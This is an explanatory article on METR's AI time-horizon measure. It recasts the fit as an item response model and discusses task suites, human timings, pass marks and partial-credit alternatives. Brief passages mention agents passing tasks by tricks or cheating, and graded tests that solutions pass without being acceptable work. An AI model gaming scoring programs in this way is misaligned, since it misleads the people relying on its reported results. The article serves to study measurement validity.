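# The AI time horizon fit as an item response model with human completion time as difficulty

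## What is measured: tasks, human times and agent runs

The time horizon measures what AI agents can do, in units of human working time. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and searching the web. A time horizon of two hours means that, according to a statistical fit to the agent's results, it has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

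METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizons of leading agents had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They wanted a scale that would outlast any single benchmark. Leading agents now quickly reach the top percentage score on an ordinary benchmark's fixed set of problems, and there is no obvious way to convert a percentage on one benchmark into a percentage on another. Human working time runs from seconds to months, so a weak system from 2019 and a strong one from 2026 can be compared on the same scale.

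The chart of horizons against release dates became famous, and the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the repeated doubling of transistors on a chip. Transistors can be counted directly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a horizon is instead a statistical estimate, which other people can criticise and improve. METR observes how long people took over each task and whether an agent succeeded at it. The estimate does not use the agent's own working time, though many readers assume that it does. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

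### The tasks

METR's first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 come from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which consists of single steps from a software developer's work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One task is to pick the shell script from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md", which takes a person about three seconds. Kwa and colleagues needed tasks this short because systems from before 2023 could complete almost nothing longer.

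Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, and range from one minute to 30 hours. In a typical 56-minute task, the agent gets example files in two data formats and must infer the rules for converting one into the other, then write a program that does the conversion. The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of difficult research-engineering problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. In one of these, the agent gets a script for fine-tuning a language model and must make it run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour.

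Nearly all tasks in the suite are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores every task. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. For example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Many tasks are variants of one another, such as crosswords of several sizes, and METR groups these into task families. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks in TH1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026. To build it, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could pass by a trick. The increase in tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, matters most for recent agents.

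### Timing people

For most tasks, METR hires professionals in the three fields, with about five years of experience on average, and times their work. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They lack background on the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A "two-hour task" may therefore take someone who already knows the project much less than two hours.

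Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the SWAA tasks and 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, which METR usually sets at the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, and for three, the cube root. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. With the geometric mean, doubling a time and halving it are equal steps in opposite directions, which suits a method that uses the logarithm of time throughout.

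Some tasks have no usable timings. In TH1, researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. In TH1.1, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks rely on an expert's figure. The gaps are worst where the tasks are longest: METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. (What such errors do to the horizon is a matter for a later section.)

### Running agents

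A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, which makes a single run unreliable. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs for each pair of agent and task, or about 1,360 runs per agent. METR has since reduced the number per pair to six.

Before the measured runs, METR's staff try the agent on separate practice tasks, choose the software around it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. In each measured run, the agent then works without human help until it finishes or reaches its time or text limit. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR converts each score to a success or failure.

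The result is a table with one row per run, and every horizon is estimated from such a table. Each row lists the agent, the task, the task's human time and family, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, its success rate is 0.8. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, 0.8 / 0.2, or four to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.39.

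| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |

Statisticians use log-odds because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sloped straight line eventually leaves that range. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can describe them without producing impossible success rates such as 120%. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds x back to a probability. Plotted against x, it gives the logistic curve, an S shape that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Moving from log-odds of 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while moving from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%.

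Logistic regression fits such a curve to a column of ones and zeros. It assumes that the log-odds of success change linearly with some measured quantity, which for METR is the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is an equal step, and the TH1 tasks, which range from one second to 30 hours, span nearly 17 doublings. Suppose an agent's log-odds are 1.2 for 15-minute tasks and fall by 0.6 with each doubling. They are then 0.6 at 30 minutes, 0 at one hour and −0.6 at two hours. The corresponding success rates are 77%, 65%, 50% and 35%, and the agent's time horizon is one hour.

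The line is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the line that makes the observed results most probable. For a simpler example with no line to fit, suppose an agent succeeds in three runs at a task and fails in a fourth. If its chance of success on each run is p, the probability of that sequence is p × p × p × (1 − p). This is 0.063 for p = 0.5, 0.105 for p = 0.75 and 0.073 for p = 0.9. The probability is highest at p = 0.75, the share of runs that succeeded. Logistic regression applies the same method to all of an agent's runs, choosing both the point where the curve crosses 50% and how steeply it falls. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the runs are independent. Nguyen and Fithian call that assumption "certainly wrong" for METR's data, though they add that the fitted curves may hold up despite it.

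### Ability and difficulty

Kwa and colleagues took inspiration from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests. Counting right answers ranks the pupils who sit a test, but the count depends on which questions the teacher set, so 15 out of 20 on an easy test may show less ability than 10 out of 20 on a hard one. Item response theory gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same numerical scale, and the gap between them sets the chance of a right answer.

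In the simplest version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. A pupil of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Plotting one pupil's chances against difficulty also gives a logistic curve, which falls as difficulty rises.

Normally nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so the statistician estimates them together from the whole grid of right and wrong answers. A question is hard if able pupils miss it, and pupils are able if they get hard questions right. This works, but the resulting scale has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them and the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 1.7 means nothing to someone who has not seen the test.

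In METR's model, the agents are like pupils and the tasks are like test questions, but a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time, fixed before any agent has tried it. Only the agents remain to be estimated, and their abilities come out in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian regard this anchoring as the key idea behind METR's plot, and they cite the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading ability, as a forerunner. They contrast METR's approach with the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, which also uses item response theory but has no such anchor. That index can therefore combine many benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret. The drawback of METR's choice is that two tasks that each take humans two hours get the same difficulty, even if agents find one trivial and the other hopeless.

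### Where the horizons stand in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. The table gives later horizons, measured on the TH1.1 suite. All rows except the last are METR's figures from January 2026. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had affected its measurements.

| AI model in the agent | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
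|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

A measured time horizon depends on the task suite as well as the agent. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 2.3 hours, and lowered the early GPT-4's by 35%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs.

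The intervals widen down the table because the suite was running out of tasks that the newest agents could fail. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and their human times are often guesses. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) attributes the problem to the original tasks, most of which took human contractors eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

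METR responded with a new task suite, TH2, in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update and describes those capabilities as also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some of the open-ended work calls for judgment. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

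The length of tasks that AI models can finish has continued to rise. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site *The Information* and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which would multiply horizons by ten in a year. METR found a doubling time of 131 days on TH1.1 for models released since 2023, which is a factor of about seven per year. The 2025 paper's doubling time of seven months gives a factor of little more than three, though the three figures cover different periods and different tasks.

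## The standard fit written as an item response model

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting one equation to that agent's rows in the table of runs:

p = σ(β_agent × (log h_agent − log t_task))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task, t_task is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. The human time is already known, so the fit estimates only h_agent and β_agent for each agent. When a task's human time equals h_agent, the difference in the brackets is zero and p is 50% whatever the value of β_agent, so h_agent is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β_agent, sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

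The difference in the brackets is the "ability minus difficulty" of item response theory, and each term has a counterpart there:

| Item response theory | METR's fit | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the respondent | log h_agent | The agent's runs |
| Difficulty of the item | log t_task | Human timings or expert estimates |
| Slope | β_agent | The agent's runs |

A chart of horizons on a logarithmic axis is therefore a chart of abilities. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI takes the natural logarithm of each METR horizon before analysing the trend, because this makes progress roughly linear.

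Multiplying out the brackets gives log-odds = α − β log t, where α = β log h. Statistical software usually reports α and β, and the horizon is then e^(α/β). Nguyen and Fithian use this form with logarithms to base 2, so their β is the drop in log-odds for each doubling of human time. A slope of 0.8 in natural logarithms becomes 0.55 on their scale. The horizon is the same either way, but slopes must be converted to the same base before they can be compared. All slopes below are in natural logarithms.

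### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8. For a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 = log 4 ≈ 1.386. Multiplying by 0.8 gives log-odds of 1.109, or a success rate of 75%. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so its log-odds are −1.109 and the success rate is 25%.

| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
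| 15 minutes | 5.28 | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 3.03 | 75% |
| 1 hour | 1.74 | 64% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.57 | 36% |
| 8 hours | 0.33 | 25% |
| 16 hours | 0.19 | 16% |

Each doubling of human time multiplies the agent's odds of success by 2^(−0.8), or about 0.57. This factor is constant, but the drop in percentage points varies with task length. The success rate falls by about 14 points between one hour and two, and by only 9 between eight hours and 16. At the steepest part of the curve, each doubling lowers the success rate by about 17 percentage points times β, or 14 points here, according to a rule of thumb from a comment in the discussion of *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*.

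The Bradley–Terry model in that title is a formula for contests. It gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. METR's equation takes the same form when rearranged:

p = h^β / (h^β + t^β)

With a slope of exactly 1, the strengths are the agent's time horizon and the task's human completion time. An agent with a 120-minute horizon would succeed at a 30-minute task with probability 120 / (120 + 30), or 80%.

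### Horizons at other success rates

The same two numbers give the horizon at any success rate. Let t_p be the human time at which the predicted success rate is p. Taking log-odds of both sides of METR's equation gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t_p)

Dividing by β and moving log t_p to the left gives

log t_p = log h − (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

Exponentiating both sides removes the logarithms and leaves the formula that Alexander Barry gives in a METR research note of March 2026:

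t_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the formula returns h. At p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, so the example agent's 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 21 minutes. At p = 0.2 the bracket is 4, and the 20% horizon is about 11.3 hours. Both differ from the 50% horizon by the same factor, about 5.7.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. A shallower slope makes the ratio larger, and at β = 0.6 it is ten.

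*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) cautions that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the fit has too few parameters to estimate them separately. An agent's 80% horizon therefore depends partly on its results on much longer tasks. If it unexpectedly solves several ten-hour tasks, the whole curve shifts or tilts, which also changes its estimated reliability on 20-minute tasks.

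The dependence matters more at higher success rates. For the example agent, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 23 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could change the result.

### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest item response model takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Writing θ for ability and b for difficulty, it is

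log-odds = θ_agent − b_task

Every respondent and every item has the same slope. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, call this kind of model the one-parameter logistic model because each item has only one parameter, its difficulty.

The two-parameter model adds a slope for each item, written a:

log-odds = a_task × (θ_agent − b_task)

Psychometricians call this slope the item's discrimination. It measures how sharply the item separates respondents whose ability is above its difficulty from those whose ability is below it. When discrimination is high, success goes from unlikely to likely over a narrow range of ability. If it is zero, every respondent has the same chance of success, so responses to the item give no information about ability.

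A three-parameter model adds a minimum success rate for items that a respondent can guess. Kwa and colleagues leave this minimum out, although some of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions that a random guess gets right a quarter of the time. They report that the omission affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

METR's fit resembles the one-parameter and two-parameter models but is neither. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls it "almost" a two-parameter model. It has a slope, but the slope belongs to the agent instead of the task. It isn't a one-parameter model either, because that name refers to the number of parameters estimated for each item, and METR's fit estimates none for each task and two for each agent.

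Giving each agent its own slope also breaks a basic property of the Rasch model, that a more able respondent has a better chance of success on every item. A second agent with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1.5 would succeed on about 8% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 25% for the example agent. On 30-minute tasks, the second agent would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the example agent. The example agent has the longer 50% horizon, but the second has the longer 80% horizon (36 minutes against 21), so neither is more able on tasks of every length.

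If all agents share one slope, their curves have the same shape and never cross. An agent with a longer 50% horizon then has a longer horizon at every other success rate, and the fit becomes a Rasch-type model. Nguyen and Fithian use this shared-slope version as their baseline, partly because Barry found that it predicted unseen task families better than METR's standard fit.

### Predicting difficulty from features of the task

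The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer developed in the early 1970s, is a closer match for the shared-slope version. It extends the Rasch model by calculating an item's difficulty from its features. Fischer's original idea was to calculate a question's difficulty from the difficulty of the mental operations needed to answer it.

On an addition test, each carry might add 0.4 to a sum's difficulty and each extra digit 0.3, so a sum with two carries and one extra digit is 1.1 harder than the simplest sum on the test. The statistician estimates these two weights from the pupils' answers, rather than a separate difficulty for each sum, and can then use them to predict the difficulty of sums that no pupil has tried.

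With log human time as the only feature, and η as its weight, Fischer's model becomes

log-odds = θ_agent − η log t_task

This is METR's equation with a shared slope. The weight η is the slope β, and θ_agent is β log h_agent. The models differ greatly in how much they have to learn, as the totals for Nguyen and Fithian's data of 26 agents and 228 tasks show:

| Model | Learned per agent | Learned per task | Shared by all | Total |
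|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 254 |
| Two-parameter | 1 | 2 | 0 | 482 |
| Linear logistic, log human time only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| METR's standard fit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| METR's fit with a shared slope | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27 |

(One of the Rasch numbers and two of the two-parameter numbers only set the zero and the unit of the scale.)

Models that predict item difficulty from measured features are now called explanatory item response models. In Fischer's version, an item's difficulty must equal the predicted value exactly. Later versions add an error term, so two items with identical features can differ in difficulty. METR's fit, like Fischer's, has no error term, while the reanalyses by Moss and by Nguyen and Fithian both add one.

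### The Lexile scale and other ways of anchoring ability

Reading tests put ability on an outside scale long before METR did. The Lexile Framework, which many American schools use, measures readers and texts on the same scale. *The Lexile® Framework for Reading*, from the Idaho State Department of Education, gives 850L as an example of a measure. A pupil's measure represents reading ability and a book's represents difficulty, so a teacher can compare the two to choose a suitable book. By convention, a reader whose measure equals a text's should understand about 75% of it. METR similarly chose a 50% chance of success as the level expected when a model's ability equals a task's difficulty.

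The Lexile formula calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and how common its words are, so nobody has to read the text first. Reading experts objected that two features could not capture what makes a text hard. *Theoretical Prediction of Test Items*, an article sympathetic to the method, replies that difficulties calculated this way measure readers as accurately as difficulties estimated from readers' answers. If so, a crude formula can be good enough for measuring people even when it leaves out much of what makes an individual text hard. This result does not establish that human time predicts difficulty for agents as well as sentence length and word frequency do for readers, which would have to be tested separately on METR's tasks.

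Without this kind of anchor, the scale of an item response model has no natural unit. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks uses such a model, so its scores have no natural unit.

An analyst can also learn the task difficulties first and convert them to human time afterwards. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to results from METR and other benchmarks, then compared the learned difficulties of METR's tasks with the logarithm of their human times. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. With this line they could estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed. They found that horizons doubled about every six months, close to the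 seven months in METR's original paper.

Nguyen and Fithian call the general procedure capability anchoring and describe it in three steps. The analyst estimates difficulties and abilities from the results, relates the difficulties to an outside measurement such as human time, and converts each ability into the value of that measurement at which the agent has an even chance of success. Liu and colleagues carry out the steps in order. METR's fit combines them by assuming that difficulty increases linearly with log human time. When Nguyen and Fithian ran the steps separately, using a Rasch model and a flexible curve from time to difficulty, the results were nearly as good as those of the joint models they recommend.

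### What fixed difficulties buy and cost

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compare their method with standard item response theory and explain why they depart from it. Their fit produces a horizon directly, whereas a standard model produces an ability score that must then be converted. In a standard model, adding an agent can also change the difficulties, and with them the scores of earlier agents. METR fits each agent separately, so it can add one to its chart without changing any earlier horizon. Sharing one slope across agents would lose part of this advantage, because each new agent would slightly change every other agent's curve.

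Their remaining reason is that there are far fewer agents than tasks, so a slope for each agent requires fewer parameters than a slope for each task. This is a fair argument against the two-parameter model, but not a reason to prefer a slope for each agent over a single shared slope, which requires even fewer parameters.

Fixed difficulties also help with tasks that no agent has solved. When difficulty is estimated from agents' results, those results show only that such a task is harder than anything the agents can do, so the estimate has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the tasks that every AI model had failed in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. METR can keep its unsolved tasks because a task that takes humans 20 hours has a known difficulty before any agent solves it. Failures on the longest tasks then help limit the estimated horizons of the strongest agents.

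Human time also puts different task suites on a common scale, even if they share no tasks. Comparing suites this way assumes that an hour-long task in one is about as hard for agents as an hour-long task in another. When METR moved to TH1.1 in January 2026, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide, so the agreement only weakly supports that assumption.

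Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some tools for designing tests, including Fisher information, which measures how much an item's result would reveal about a respondent of a given ability. A test designer can use it to pick the most informative questions and get a precise score from fewer of them. Under METR's fit, all tasks of the same length are equally informative about a given agent, so a designer can use Fisher information to choose what length of task to add, but not which task of that length.

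The larger drawback is that the fit has no parameter for how much harder a task is for agents than its length suggests. Kwa and colleagues describe two tasks that were among the hardest for AI models relative to their length. In both, the agent must work out a hidden function, and each test of a guess sets the agent back. A Rasch model would give such tasks a high difficulty, so failing them would lower an agent's estimated ability only a little. In METR's fit, the failures must either affect the agent's estimated horizon and slope or count as chance.

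In the worked example, the agent has a 64% chance of success on a one-hour task. If its runs are independent, it will fail all six runs at such a task by chance only about once in 400 times. If it fails all six because the task is unusually hard for agents, the fit can assign those failures a higher likelihood only by moving the agent's whole curve, through a shorter horizon, a different slope or both, which changes the predictions for every other task. An unusually easy task has the opposite effect. If a suite has many tasks of each length, these effects may roughly cancel out, but that is less likely among the few very long tasks that matter most for the strongest agents.

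Barry did not try learning the task difficulties or fitting a separate slope for each task, though he lists both as reasonable changes. He thought it fairly unlikely that more complex models of this kind would move the horizons outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the upper end of the interval is several times the lower end.

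## Turning scores into success or failure

The standard fit requires a 1 or a 0 for every run, but many of METR's tasks return other values. A scoring program gives each HCAST run a number from 0 to 1. Many HCAST tasks return only 0 or 1, while others give partial credit. The RE-Bench tasks return measurements such as the logarithm of a script's running time or the percentage of programming problems solved. METR sets a pass mark for each task with non-binary scores and records a success when a run's score reaches it. The SWAA tasks need no pass mark because each answer is either right or wrong.

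### Where the pass marks come from

Kwa and colleagues chose pass marks to represent human performance. In HCAST, the pass mark is the target score people were trying to reach when METR timed them. METR also uses it to decide which human attempts were successful, and therefore which times to include in the geometric mean. So a task's human time is the time people needed to reach the same standard that METR applies to agents.

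In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the highest score they could, so all its tasks are rated at eight hours. METR sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If their scores were spread evenly around that average, about half of these people would fail. They could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged a 4% success rate on RE-Bench and o3 averaged 40%.

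### The same scores under two pass marks

Suppose an agent attempts a task that takes humans four hours. It makes ten runs and scores 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.95. The table shows the results under two pass marks. The last column gives the 50% horizon fitted to this task alone, assuming the agent's slope is 0.8.

| Pass mark | Successes | Log-odds | Implied horizon |
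|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 6.6 hours |
| 0.8 | 3 of 10 | −0.85 | 1.4 hours |

The agent does the same work in both rows. Raising the pass mark lowers the log-odds of success by 1.25, which has the same effect as making the task 4.8 times as long. But the recorded human time is still four hours, so the extra difficulty shows up in the fit as lower agent ability.

People would also need longer to reach 0.8 than 0.6, so an analyst who raised an HCAST pass mark should time people again, or at least discard the human attempts that fell short of the new mark. Neither remedy would change the eight-hour rating in RE-Bench, because METR set it before anyone started work.

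### What the pass mark loses and gains

With a pass mark of 0.8, a run that scores 0.79 counts the same as one that scores 0.15. Two agents can both have a success rate of zero on a hard task even if one gets much further. A modest rise in raw score can also take an agent from failing every run to passing every run. Claude Opus 4.6 made a jump of that size in success rate over its predecessor on one RE-Bench task.

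The variance of the scores gives a rough measure of the lost information. If scores between 0 and 1 have mean m, their variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), and it reaches that limit only when every score is 0 or 1. The ten invented scores have a mean of 0.61 and about a quarter of the maximum variance, so they determine the agent's average score about as precisely as 40 pass-or-fail results with the same mean would. This extra precision reduces the noise between runs but does not make up for the small number of tasks, which Barry, in a note for METR (2026), considers the main source of uncertainty in the horizons.

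In return, a success on any task means roughly the same thing, that the agent did about as well as a capable person. By contrast, a raw score of 0.5 may be easy to get on one task and beyond most experts on another. The pass or fail result also depends only on the order of the scores. If a program records a script's running time as a logarithm instead of in seconds, the same runs pass, but the average score changes. The likelihood also stays simple and needs no assumption about how partial scores are distributed.

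### METR's check with continuous scores

Kwa and colleagues tested this choice by recalculating the horizons from the continuous scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon about doubled, to nearly two hours. They think continuous scores extract more information from the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks but overstate recent agents' horizons, because averaging 0.5 on a task is usually easier than matching human performance half the time. For example, an agent that scores 0.5 on every run would get half credit under continuous scoring but none under a pass mark of 0.8.

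They also expect continuous scoring to exaggerate the growth of horizons over time, because longer tasks are more likely to give partial credit, which helps recent agents most. Their finding that o3 lay above the long-run trend still held in the check. The check used a slightly earlier version of their data and success criteria, so the doubling is only a rough estimate of the effect of scoring alone.

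### Models that keep partial scores

Fractional logistic regression requires the smallest change to the standard fit. It chooses the curve that maximises the sum, over all runs, of

s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)

where s is the score and p is the prediction from METR's equation. A score of 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a success and three-tenths of a failure. The log-likelihood in Barry's note already has this form, with s as the agent's success rate over several runs at a task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) likewise fits the logistic curve to success rates on parts of other benchmarks. Where only a total percentage is available, METR fixes the slope at about 0.87, its average on METR's own tasks, because one number cannot determine both a horizon and a slope.

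With partial scores, p is an expected score instead of a probability of success. The method assumes only that scores average p. The formula is no longer a true likelihood, so the usual standard errors do not apply. Resampling the data, as METR does, still gives a measure of uncertainty.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, applied the method to MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. For some AI models they had the probability that the model gave to the right option, and for others only whether the answer was right. They fit one two-parameter item response model to both kinds of data. In simulations, adding AI models with probabilities improved estimates of question difficulty and discrimination more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong data to an already precise set of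 probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method weighted both equally. In the real data, estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two testing procedures. Combining the two kinds of score assumes that they have the same expected value, and the shifts give reason to doubt this for MMLU.

The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, divides scores into ordered levels and gives each level its own difficulty:

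P(score reaches level k) = σ(a(θ − b_k))

The difficulties b₁, b₂, … increase from level to level. The probability of finishing at exactly level k is the probability of reaching level k minus the probability of reaching level k + 1. Kwa and colleagues used a suitable scale in a small side study, where the maintainers of a METR codebase graded agents' work on real programming problems. They gave 0 for work that needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 for work that needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 for acceptable work with small blemishes, and 1 for work that was acceptable as it stood. If a = 1 and an agent's ability minus the three difficulties is 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, its chances of reaching the three upper levels are 82%, 62% and 38%. The chances of the four grades, from lowest to highest, are then 18%, 20%, 24% and 38%.

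Under this model, a pass mark at any level gives an ordinary logistic curve with the same slope and a different difficulty. The analyst could therefore replace b_k with the logarithm of the time people need to reach level k, and the horizon would still mark a 50% chance of reaching a stated standard. But METR would then need several human times per task, and it already lacks timings for many of its longest tasks.

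*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the graded response model to study AI models that grade other systems' output. Output quality takes the place of ability, and differently worded versions of the grading prompt take the place of test questions. Yes-or-no criteria have only one threshold, so the graded response model reduces to the two-parameter model.

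The partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, extends the Rasch model by comparing neighbouring levels:

log(P(level k) / P(level k − 1)) = θ − δ_k

Here δ_k is the difficulty of the step from level k − 1 to level k. If ability minus step difficulty is again 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for the three steps, the chances of the four grades, from lowest to highest, are 6%, 26%, 43% and 26%. Unlike in the graded response model, the step difficulties need not increase, so a later step can be easier than an earlier one. With more than two levels, though, the chance of reaching a pass mark no longer follows an exact logistic curve. The model therefore suits METR's horizon less well, because METR defines the horizon by passing or failing.

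For scores that vary continuously, the analyst can use a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

s ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

The scores have mean p and variance p(1 − p) / (1 + φ), so a larger φ brings them closer to p. Many HCAST tasks return scores of exactly 0 or 1, which an ordinary beta distribution cannot handle, so an analyst would have to add separate probabilities for those two values. Nguyen and Fithian also use a beta distribution, but they apply it to an agent's chance of passing a task rather than to the scores.

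Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, avoid the problem with a normal distribution whose mean is p and whose variance is k × p(1 − p). Setting k to 1 gives the variance of pass-or-fail results, and a smaller k means more precise scores. The ten invented scores would give a k of about 0.25. A normal distribution allows impossible scores below 0 or above 1, but the variance here shrinks as p approaches either limit. The team tested 21 AI models on summarisation, translation and other text-generation tasks, using a procedure that picks the most informative items for each model. With 2% of the items, their rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with the full rankings. Partial scores can rank AI models efficiently, but a horizon also requires a given score to mean about the same thing from task to task.

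### Passing the tests and doing the job

All of these models take the scoring program's output as given. A program can check whether code produces the right results more easily than whether the code is readable or well documented. Developers can also train AI models on any task that a program can grade. METR notes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that this makes it hard to create automatically graded tasks that do not overestimate performance on real work.

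METR (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real programming problems from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had solved them in 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points, which is close to what the model's one-hour horizon would predict. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand, and none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

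Four of those 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not work correctly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The sample is very small, and mature projects like these have unusually strict standards. An agent whose solutions were acceptable 10% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of producing no acceptable solutions in 15 attempts.

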